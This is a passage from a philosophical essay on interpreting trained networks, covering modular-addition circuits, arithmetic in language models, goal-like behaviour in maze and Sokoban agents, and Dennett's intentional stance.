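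They also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, and removing any other frequency did no harm. When they blocked all ten directions through which the output layer reads the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers. When they kept the key frequencies and removed almost everything else, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones.

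The same measurements show how the mechanism developed. During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the examples. It answered those correctly but failed on new pairs, and it did not yet use the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its accuracy hardly changed, but removing the key frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training examples, because the general method was developing alongside the memorised answers. By pass 14,000, the memorised answers had largely gone and accuracy on new pairs had risen sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The networks never generalised without weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training, or some similar pressure. Weight decay favours the general method because that method works with smaller weights than the memorised answers need.

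In the terms of Evans's toy language, the network started with something like one state per sentence and ended up with states that all the sentences share.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and argued that some of them use a different algorithm. They called the method described above the clock and the other one the pizza. The pizza method also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles.

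An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The pairs 10 and 3, 8 and 5, and 7 and 6 all add up to 1 o'clock. If we draw a straight line between the two numbers in each pair, the midpoints of all three lie on one line through the centre of the clock, at 15 degrees from the vertical. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. Pairs with a different sum have their midpoints on a different line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which thin slice of the pizza it is in.

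The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. Using several circles compensates for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. With only one circle left, a pizza network got 32.8% of the answers right. With three it got 91.4%, and with six it got all of them.

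The two algorithms give a candidate c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Both kinds of network answered every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues had to tell them apart by the scores behind the answers and by how those scores responded to small changes in the internal representations of a and b. In one network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart a and b were. When they isolated a single circle in that network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

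Later work casts doubt on whether these were two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouping the neurons by frequency and looking at the inputs each group receives. In the supposed clock network, these inputs formed the same flat disc as in the pizza network, the pattern produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the networks do not get their products of sines and cosines as the clock account supposes. The results of the experiments that removed frequencies still hold, and both formulas contain the cosine of w(a + b − c).

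The number of algorithms also depends on how finely we distinguish them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes clocks and pizzas as two versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition is met by 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second by 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both. A prime such as 113 can't be factored this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. In the example above, frequency 14 leaves 5, 13 and 21 as candidates, and frequency 35 rules out 5 and 21. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only logarithmically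 with the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

The clock and the pizza could therefore be different algorithms at one level of description and the same algorithm at another. Zhong and colleagues' general point holds even if their example fails, because the two formulas would give the same answers through different steps.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from text, along with everything else, so they are a less artificial case than a network that only adds. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three of them adding numbers up to 99. The best, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, got 98% of the sums right.

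Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activations for a number approximately follow a helix. One component grows steadily with the number, and the others go round circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 fall at the same point, so this circle encodes the last digit. To test whether the models use the helix, they gave them a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with those the helix predicts for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activations. Activations predicted by a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09.

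"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models then combine the helices of a and b into a helix for a + b, as in the clock algorithm. The evidence for this step is weaker than for the representation, since a sum could appear on a helix even if the network didn't compute it by rotation. The helix is also incomplete. On multiplication by 1.5, it recovered only 5.16 of 7.86 points, less than a same-sized generic summary of the activations.

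*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model seems to calculate 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 into February. It does not seem to turn halfway round a circle, even though its activations for the names of the twelve months form one.

The best evidence comes from patching. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on the question about August and copied part of the activations from a middle layer into an unrelated sum. The model's answer to the sum tended to become 14, or sometimes 114. If the model had already wrapped around the 12-month year at this point, the answer should have been 2. Across many such questions, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never gave a month. Patching also worked in the other direction, with activations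 from 6 + 8 leading the model to answer February.

The same mechanism handles weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. It depends heavily on 28 neurons, 0.2% of their layer, which fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the accuracy of ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Together, the 28 neurons look like a shared causal factor in addition, whatever the numbers count.

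The circle of months illustrates why a probe is not enough. The model does represent the months on a circle, and a probe finds that circle at the word "August". But where the model combines August with six, probes find no such circle for the answer. The answer appears on a circle only several layers later. Feucht and colleagues don't explain how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model.

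### Whose trigonometry is it?

The small network adds modulo 113. It contains quantities that correspond to sines and cosines, and these combine approximately as the identities for the sum of two angles require. But it does not know trigonometry in any ordinary sense. It takes in two symbols from a set of 113 and outputs a score for each symbol in the set, so it has no way to state an identity or work out the height of a tree from its shadow.

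Evans's criterion gives a less obvious reason to doubt that the network knows trigonometry. The identities hold for any two angles, so if a single state in the network corresponded to the general rule, damaging that state should spoil the calculation at every frequency. But most neurons work at a single frequency, including 44 at frequency 14, and removing one frequency leaves the other four in place. The network therefore resembles the speaker with a separate state for every sentence. It has five instances of the identities and apparently no state that corresponds to the general rule. The case for attributing tacit knowledge of addition modulo 113 to the network is much stronger, since the same neurons contribute to thousands of different sums.

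It is also unclear why the theory should be trigonometry. If we treat each point on a circle as a complex number, multiplying two of them adds their angles. Written out, this multiplication consists of exactly the products in the identities, so the network mirrors complex multiplication just as well. A student can know one of these theories without having heard of the other. Nothing in the network favours either theory, just as nothing in the speech of Quine's Danish boys shows which grammar they learned.

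The people who explain the network choose the theory. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, points out that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure, which means patterns made up of regular waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a case where the familiar waves were the wrong tool. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which researchers took as a sign of a messier algorithm.

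The network became simple to describe when researchers relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to give it. Modulo 7, for example, 3² is 2, 3³ is 6 and 3⁵ is 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵ = 5, which is correct because 12 divided by 7 leaves remainder 5. This relabelling turns multiplication into addition, and it shows that the network uses a few frequencies after all. But researchers also need mechanics to explain a falling stone, so needing a theory to explain a system is no evidence either way about whether the system knows that theory.

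Unlike the small network, Llama-3.1-8B was presumably trained on many trigonometry textbooks, and it can write out the identities when asked. But nothing in these experiments suggests that this ability is involved when it adds 6 and 8. Similarly, the physicist who knows mechanics still catches the ball by watching the angle of gaze.

### Is compression a kind of understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend a more generous view. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers. On their account, a model has *conceptual understanding* when one internal feature unites different appearances of the same thing, as when a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds both to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. It has *state-of-the-world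 understanding* when it connects such features to represent facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has *principled understanding* when a compact circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts.

Some writers cite grokking as evidence against the view that language models merely retrieve statistical patterns. The small network partly supports their argument. Early in training, it had memorised about 3,800 answers, none of which helped it produce another. Later, it used one method that also worked for about 8,900 pairs of numbers outside its training data. Describing both stages only as pattern matching would be misleading.

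However, the network compressed a table of sums. If it understands any principle, that principle is addition modulo 113, and trigonometry is only the means. Compactness also seems too easy to achieve to show understanding. Two dials, one inside the other and each marked with the numbers from 0 to 112, can add in the same way. When the inner dial's 0 is next to 55 on the outer dial, its 71 is next to 13, which is the sum of 55 and 71 modulo 113. The dials handle every pair by a single principle without storing any sums, but few people would say that they understand addition.

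Beckmann and Queloz could reply that a model understands addition only if it discovered its circuit. But if an engineer typed the trained model's final weights into a new network by hand, the two networks would work identically, and it would be odd if only one of them understood addition.

A better reply is that understanding should carry over to new situations, as Beckmann and Queloz also expect. This can be tested. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a small transformer on sums modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers, such as b + 4 where b = 3. The network used the same adding module for letters and plain numbers. It got 99.4% right on number pairs that had not appeared in training in any form, and 99.6% on letters in positions where they had not appeared in training. However, its training included sums with letters, and when sums of two letters were less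 than about a fifth as common as sums of plain numbers, it did not generalise to all of them. The network of Nanda and colleagues cannot do sums modulo 114, because it has no symbol for 113.

Llama-3.1-8B applies its method much more widely, to months, weekdays and hours as well as plain sums. But Feucht and colleagues found that it cannot do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, even though counting months is arithmetic modulo 12. It also often fails to use a sum it has computed correctly. Patching recovered the correct sum for 63% of the month questions it got wrong, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

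Beckmann and Queloz have since moved towards a view that fits such results better. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), they compare a language model to a jury that works in relays and whose members vary widely in quality. They now treat compression into a rule as one of several marks of understanding, and they no longer take success in one respect as a good reason to expect success in the others. They still want to speak of understanding, because people who rely on a model need to know whether a sound mechanism produced its answer.

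A compact mechanism controls the small network's sums, and removing the key frequencies destroys them. Calling this understanding is harmless if the word means no more than that, but anyone who therefore expects the network to explain its method or switch to another modulus will be wrong.

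## Can goal-seeking in a trained policy be explained without goals?

People are more likely to attribute goals to an agent than to a network that does arithmetic. A program that crosses a maze to reach a piece of cheese, or pushes a box the long way round a wall, seems to want something and to have a plan for getting it. Researchers have examined the internals of several such agents, most of them trained by reinforcement learning, and can partly explain their behaviour in terms of activations and weights.

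### What the reward does

Since training rewards such an agent, it is tempting to say that the agent wants reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this does not follow. His argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly in the light of the rewards its actions bring. In the simplest of them, called REINFORCE, each weight w changes by

Δw = ηR × ∂(log p)/∂w

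where p is the probability the network gave to the action it took, R is the reward that followed and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a small network has to go left or right at a fork. It computes a score z = w₁c + w₂k and goes right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here c is 1 if the cheese is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and k does the same for a certain corner of the maze. Both weights start at 0, so the probability is 50%. During training the cheese is always in that corner, so c and k are always equal. If the network goes right, finds the cheese and gets a reward of 10, then with a learning rate of 0.1 each weight grows by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. The next time both are on the right, the network goes right with a probability of 73%. The two weights stay equal as they grow, however long training lasts, so if someone then puts the cheese on the left and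 leaves the corner on the right, the two terms cancel and the network is equally likely to go either way.

R appears in the rule that changes the weights but not in the formula for z, and after training nobody needs to compute it. Training has left tendencies to move towards cheese and towards a corner, neither of which is a tendency to move towards reward.

Turner argues that agents trained to get a lot of reward need not seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for agents that go to red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue food, friends and other things that used to go along with it. The essay *Making the “stance” explicit* argues in Dennett's terms that we can describe what training shaped a system to do, but it doesn't follow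 directly that the system has this as its goal, or has any goal.

An agent could still come to seek reward. Turner's test is whether it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He has since acknowledged that language models are a harder case than he thought in 2022, because they have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it could strengthen reasoning about reward. Finding out what a policy seeks therefore requires experiments, not just knowledge of the reward function.

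### The cheese and the corner

The fork is a simplified version of a real case. Langosco and colleagues trained a network with 3.5 million weights on 100,000 random mazes. The network receives a picture of the maze and moves an agent one step at a time, starting from the bottom left. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. When the cheese was somewhere else, the trained agent sometimes went to it and sometimes passed the turning that led to it and continued towards the corner.

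In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first asked when the agent goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner. They collected 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the two diverge, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time using the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the length of the path from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese made a difference even after they controlled for path length. Someone who wanted the cheese and knew the maze would care only about how far they had to walk, so this looks more like a response to how close the cheese appears in the image.

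Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In eleven of these channels, high values mark the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

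They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and it worked less well the further the location was from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

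The explanation with goals is that the agent wants to reach both the cheese and the top-right corner, and wants the cheese more than the corner when the cheese is close. The explanation without goals is that eleven channels and some unidentified parts of the network mark where the cheese is, and later layers raise the probability of moves towards the marked place, especially if it is nearby. Other parts raise the probability of moves towards the top right. Past updates strengthened both tendencies because both led to reward.

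Both versions predict that the agent will often follow the cheese to a new place, but only the second predicts that changing one number will send it to an empty square while the cheese is in plain view. The first can accommodate this result in two ways: the edit may have given the agent a new goal, or the agent may still want cheese and mistake the empty square for its location. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the channels track the cheese's location, which is closer to the content of a belief. Whether the agent moves towards that location depends on how later layers use the information. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations, the agent often behaved as if it could not see the cheese, which also fits the view that these edits change its beliefs about the cheese rather than its goal.

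So the mechanism partly shows what "wants the cheese" consists of, which is a state that tracks the cheese and later processing that turns that state into movement. But it doesn't support the idea that the agent has a single goal it pursues by any available means. An explanation in terms of training updates may also let researchers predict which pulls will develop. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains maze agents to pursue objects with a particular colour and shape, some in two stages with a different object in each. It then tests a method for predicting from the training sequence which objects the agents will prefer afterwards.

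### Plans in Sokoban

The maze agent could be choosing each step without planning ahead, much as a fielder adjusts their running without working out where the ball will land. Succeeding this way is harder in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well. It is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a simulator of the game to try out moves. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It solves more puzzles when made to stand still for a few steps at the start, perhaps because this allows more computation before it moves.

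In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an agent plans. They say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes on the activations at each square of the board to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so they were not simply reading the information from the positions of the boxes and walls. The predictions for all the squares together usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

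The routes also changed while the agent stood still. In some puzzles, the probes first showed a short route that a wall blocked, and then a longer one that worked. The predictions became steadily more accurate over five steps of waiting.

To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. It normally took the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never steps here" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In 200 similar levels where a box could be pushed along either a short or a long route, the success rate was 56 to 81%. Random vectors of similar size worked in about 30% of cases or fewer. After successful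 interventions, the probes often showed a new plan covering the whole long route, although the researchers had marked only its start.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how another network of the same design produces its routes. They could read the routes directly from individual channels, without probes. For example, a high value at a square in one channel means that a box on that square will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold routes in this way. Erasing what these 59 channels carry over from one step to the next reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, they also tested a random 37 of the route channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

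The routes grow from both ends. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 5, so the box must go right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first marks square 1, because the box is there, and square 4, because a push from there reaches the target. Certain weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then copy this activity to neighbouring squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. An idealised network that extends the route by one square at each end per pass would mark squares 2 and 3 on the next pass, completing the route. Other weights let routes turn corners, but they are weaker, so routes tend to go straight where they can.

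If a wall blocks a route, the network puts a negative value there. The same weights carry the negative value back along the route and erase the route, which leaves room for another. When two routes start from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that cause this suppression in one example, both routes stayed active.

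We can describe the agent as planning: it looks for a way to get each box to a target, drops routes that turn out to be blocked, and prefers short routes because every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. We can also describe the same behavior without the word "plan". Activity spreads through direction-specific channels from boxes and targets, negative values spread back from obstacles, and the channel with the strongest activity at a box's square determines which way the box goes.

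The first version is much easier to use. Someone who knows only the rules of Sokoban can apply it to a new puzzle and predict roughly what the agent will do, without computing any activations. But it gives the wrong explanation for the preference for short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity in the channels doesn't decrease with the length of a route, as it should if it represented a penalty for each step. The agent chooses a short route because its two ends meet sooner. In the idealised network, a route of four pushes is complete after one pass and a route of eight after three. If this is right, changing which route is completed first should make the agent choose a longer one, even if the penalty for each step stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues report doing this. They also strengthened the plan extension weights by a factor of 1.4, which let a network trained on 10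 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. The description of the agent as a planner doesn't suggest either intervention.

The agent's behaviour therefore fits the rule "take the route that loses less reward", but the part that chooses the route does not correspond to that rule. The loss may still be represented elsewhere in the network. During training, a separate output estimates how much reward is still to come, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares. That estimate helps adjust the weights but does not choose the moves.

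The mechanistic account supports attributing a plan to the agent much better than it supports attributing a preference. The network has states that correspond to future moves, it extends and prunes them in ways that reflect the effects of pushes and walls, and changing them changes what the agent does. This mechanism shows what it is for the agent to have a plan. These findings are close to what Bush and colleagues required of planning, although their own evidence that the agent evaluates its routes came mostly from looking at examples.

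Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. As evidence, they cite the planning process and the route activations, which act somewhat like a measure of value but differ from the reward. The term is defensible if any search for a route to a target counts. But the targets come from the picture of the board, and the account gives no evidence that the network could apply the same search to a different aim.

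### Readable but not used

Much of the work on planning and goals relies on probes alone. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food and water in a large simulated landscape while avoiding predators. They could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal state, which they take as a strong sign of planning. But an agent that had learned to visit remembered food patches in a fixed order would be just as predictable, even if it never compared alternatives. They themselves suggest that planning may not be all-or-nothing.

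Language models that act as agents raise the same problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square on a grid. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid and several of the agent's upcoming moves. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. We could say that the agent has a minor goal of collecting keys, or that training on text in which keys are usually worth having may have left it with a tendency to move towards them, like the maze agent's tendency to move towards the corner. Only the second account would lead us to expect similar effects from coins or treasure chests.

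*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in which probes would have misled us. Luo and colleagues put three language models on 5 × 5 grids where the agent sees only the squares next to it and has to remember the rest. The models often walked back and forth between the same squares. At each step, the researchers worked out the best move given what the agent had seen so far, and trained a probe to read that move from the model's activations. In 34 to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move and the agent picked a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

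When Luo and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction the probe reads, the agent's preferences hardly changed. Pushing as hard as they did in their other method had an effect at some layers, but not a consistent one. These results are some evidence against the natural description that the agent knew the better move but didn't make it, because strengthening that knowledge should have helped.

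For example, suppose one unit's activation is v + n, where v is how much better it is to go left and n is something irrelevant, and another unit's activation is just n. A probe can recover v perfectly by subtracting the second from the first. But if later layers add the two, they get v + 2n, and when n is large the agent will often go the wrong way even though a probe can recover v. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raises the first unit and lowers the second by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. Raising only the first unit, as an increase in v would, does increase the sum.

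The method that worked follows a similar idea. Luo and colleagues measured how activations change when the values of the moves change, for example because a square is blocked instead of free, and then pushed the activations in that direction. When they used the probe to choose the better move and this method to promote it, the weakest model reached the goal in 30 of 100 test grids instead of 14. The other two models improved from 58 to 64 and from 59 to 68.

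In this case, the explanation without mental terms is more accurate as well as more detailed. "It knows the better move" suggests a state that is available to guide action, but the information found in the experiments mostly failed to guide it. It is also unclear whether the model or the probe computes the values. The activations contain an accurate map of the squares seen so far, and the probe could be computing the values from that map. The probe beat a simple rule that ignores obstacles, but comparing it with a probe trained on the map alone would help to show how much of the computation the model had already done.

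Other studies also found that probes can read information that a model makes little use of. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes could read many facts about Sudoku puzzles and mazes from a network's activations, but removing the directions they used did about as little harm as removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features that only a probe relies on from those that the model relies on too. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the probe-only features, which mainly changed the probe's output.

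The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes an attempt to extend the Sokoban method to two agents that must choose different corridors. After five steps, a probe on one agent's activations predicted quite reliably which corridor the other was heading for. Adding the probe's vector for a different corridor to those activations slightly changed the agent's next move but not where it ended up. The same kind of intervention had worked in Sokoban, and its limited effect here shows that its success there was not guaranteed.

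### Intent without planning

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that an agent can intend an outcome without planning. System 1 is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow, deliberate thinking he calls System 2. Ashton and Franklin also have a practical reason for attributing intentions to algorithms, because some offences, such as fraud, are defined partly by intent, and nobody could apply those laws to an algorithm if algorithms had no intentions.

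People often act intentionally out of habit, as when an experienced driver changes gear without first thinking about it. Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. They suggest that a model-free agent wants what its reward function directly rewards. If an action led to that result during training, training made the action more likely, and they treat this as the equivalent of the belief. The agent acts as it does because of that history, so it also meets the third condition.

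The maze agent is a problem for the first step. Its training rewarded it for reaching the cheese, so on this account it wants the cheese even when it walks past the cheese to an empty corner. One could reply that it wants the cheese and has a mistaken habit about where to find it. But then we can no longer use the reward function to predict what the agent will do in a new maze, and we still have to study the pulls inside it.

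Ashton and Franklin themselves wonder whether, in the second step, they are "stretching belief too far". As they describe it, a model-free agent looks up an action for each situation without predicting what will follow. The driver, by contrast, could say what changing gear is for and would stop doing it in an automatic car. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whom they draw, holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A policy that learned by trial and error may never have done so. Ashton and Franklin conclude that it may be possible to call these agents intentional only in conjunction with the environment that trained them. That is a considerable concession, because an intention is supposed to be a state of the agent that helps explain what it does after it leaves that environment.

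They also consider Duff's test, which is whether the agent would regard its action as a failure if the result did not occur. Many agents estimate future reward, so one could count a result that falls short of the estimate as disappointment. But in the Sokoban network the estimate doesn't determine the moves, so a shortfall would show that the estimate was wrong, not what the agent was trying to do.

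The Sokoban studies also undermine the premise that model-free agents cannot look ahead. "Model-free" describes the training setup, from which we can infer little about what the trained network contains. Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that encode where a push will take a box, and activity that marks pushes many steps before they happen. If such an agent blocks a corridor with a box, researchers can check whether that push was part of a route to a target or a by-product of moving something else. The result would be better evidence about what the agent was doing than its reward function, which is the same in both cases.

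## What does a purely mechanistic explanation leave out?

Dennett built a theory around the kind of prediction we can make by treating the Sokoban agent as a planner. His main example was also a game-playing machine.

### One chess program, three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, one works out the move from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature. This would be absurdly laborious for a whole game, but it is the only stance from which one can predict breakdowns, such as the computer doing nothing because it isn't plugged in. From the *design stance*, one relies on what each part is for and assumes that it works. The parts may be transistors, multipliers, or routines that propose moves and check their consequences. From the *intentional stance*, one credits the computer with goals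 and information and predicts that it will make the most rational move given them.

Suppose a chess computer can capture either an undefended rook or an undefended pawn. Its opponent, using the intentional stance, assumes it wants to win and expects it to capture the rook, which is worth about five pawns. But a programmer has mistyped the value of a rook as 0.5 instead of 5, so the computer captures the pawn. Anyone who had read the table of values could have predicted this from the design stance. If the processor is about to overheat, both predictions may fail, and only someone who knows the state of the hardware can predict the failure.

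Dennett therefore regards the choice of stance as practical. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. He adds that our predictions are the same whether we say the computer has "beliefs" or just stored information. But the computer must possess the information in the sense of being able to use it, unlike someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language they can't read. Dennett thinks this notion of possession is as intentional as belief.

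Most mechanistic explanations of trained networks belong to the design stance. An attention head that passes on information about the previous word has a function, although no engineer gave it one and researchers had to discover it by experiment. Dennett allows for functions that no engineer assigned, since gardeners also take the design stance when they predict that heavy pruning will make a plant's foliage denser.

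### The queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." In a comment quoted by Cummins (1986) in *Inexplicit Information*, Dennett says the remark is useful because an opponent can usually count on chasing that queen around the board, yet the program contains no explicit representation like "I should get my queen out early". A list of everything the program explicitly represents would therefore leave out its tendency to bring the queen out early, which matters to its opponents.

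Cummins describes three ways a chess program could come to move its queen out too early. It might evaluate moves by its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to find in the opening, the program will reach the queen too soon. It might instead use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. Or it might contain an instruction to move the queen early, which it executes without representing it in any form that it could reason about or check against evidence. Cummins denies that executing such a rule amounts to believing it, any more than a rubber band believes it should stretch when pulled.

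The designer's remark fits all three programs, but they would respond differently to changes. Giving less weight to aggression would help the program that considers its least valuable pieces first. The program with poor tactics would keep its queen at home against opponents too weak to exploit those tactics. The program with the instruction would keep moving its queen early in both cases. The remark is a good guide for someone about to play against the program, but a programmer couldn't tell from it what to fix.

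### What a perfect predictor would miss

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, which suggests that we may need the intentional stance only because we can't calculate fast enough. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* sets out the resulting objection that if the Martians don't need to treat us as believers, whether someone is a believer seems to depend on who is watching. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss something "perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour that can only be described from the intentional stance.

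In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars on a white background. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can describe the bars briefly and then list the nine exceptions in about 90 bits, since ten bits are enough to pick out one dot in 900. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits for the exceptions. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, describing the bars saves nothing and the pattern is gone. So a pattern can be real despite many exceptions, and even if nobody has noticed it.

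His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on, and every other cell is off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid and is enough to predict every future state. Yet some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider", for example, is a pattern of five on cells that keeps reappearing one square further along a diagonal, although no cell moves.

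One could in principle build a computer out of gliders and other such objects and have it play chess against itself. The computer might need around ten trillion cells. Someone who applied the rule to each cell would predict everything that happened, but might never realise that the computer was playing chess. Someone who did realise this could often predict what the cells would do next by finding a good chess move.

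*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a related point about animals. Explaining a piece of behaviour by what the animal wants and thinks groups it with other cases in which the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A chemical explanation would miss what these cases have in common. Similarly, two Sokoban agents could have quite different weights and still both push boxes to targets by sensible routes. A full list of each agent's activations would leave out this similarity.

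This shows that a particle-by-particle or weight-by-weight account can miss real patterns, but it doesn't show that we always need beliefs and desires to describe them. A glider in the Game of Life is one such pattern, and we can describe it without saying that it wants anything. The small networks that add modulo 113 use different frequencies, but they all add, and we can say so without mental terms. We have to decide case by case whether we need mental terms, by checking whether they capture regularities that a purely functional description misses.

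### Completeness, usefulness and exclusion

Three questions about a mechanistic account are easy to confuse: whether it is complete, whether it is the most useful one, and whether its truth rules out an account in terms of beliefs and desires.

A complete mechanistic account of a trained network is possible in principle. The weights, the input and the procedure for running the network, including any random choices, determine every output, so no output needs a belief as an additional cause. Still, a list of all these numbers implies many regularities without stating them, just as the rule of the Game of Life implies the path of a glider.

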